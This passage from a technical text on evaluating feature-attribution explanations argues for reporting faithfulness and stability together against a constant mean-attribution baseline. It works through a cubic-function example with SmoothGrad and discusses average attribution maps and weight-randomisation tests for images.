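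The evidence covers few tasks, and it is less clear what holds for others. Tadesse and colleagues rank smoothness above faithfulness for detecting a model's biases, citing a 2022 study, but elsewhere in the same paper they cite Nofshin and colleagues for the view that faithfulness is essential. Robustness is also desirable only up to a point, since an explanation optimised for robustness alone would be the same for every input.

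### A constant explanation as a control

The simplest safeguard is to report both faithfulness and stability for every method on the same inputs, and to include a constant explanation in the comparison. The mean attribution over the dataset is a good choice. If the faithfulness measure is gradient matching, the mean gradient has the lowest error of any constant explanation.

The cubic has a mean gradient of 4 when inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2. The table gives the mean max-sensitivity at $r = 0.1$ and the mean squared gradient error for five explanations.

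| Explanation | Max-sensitivity | Gradient error | Share of the constant's error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, $3x^2$ | 0.63 | 0 | 100% |
| Halfway between the gradient and 4 | 0.315 | 3.2 | 75% |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 1$ | 0.63 | 9 | 30% |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 2$ | 0.63 | 144 | −1,025% |
| Constant, 4 | 0 | 12.8 | 0% |

The constant explanation in the last row gives a baseline for judging whether an error of 9 or 144 is large. SmoothGrad at $\sigma = 2$ is worse than the constant on both measures, so there is no reason to use it here as a stable approximation of the gradient. The halfway explanation halves the sensitivity and keeps three quarters of the advantage over the constant. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the task.

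The faithfulness measure should suit both the explanation's intended use and the stability score. If people will apply the explanation to changes of a certain size, infidelity should be measured with changes of that size. The faithfulness measure can use rankings if the stability score compares rankings, but it must depend on magnitudes if the stability score does.

For images, the control can be the average attribution map over many pictures, used unchanged for every picture. Photographs often have their subject near the middle, so this map may do well on tests that remove or reveal the highest-ranked pixels. If a method only matches the map's score, these tests give no evidence that its explanations depend on the particular picture. Randomising the network's weights can then test whether the explanations depend on the model. The average map fails this test because it stays the same when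 the weights change.
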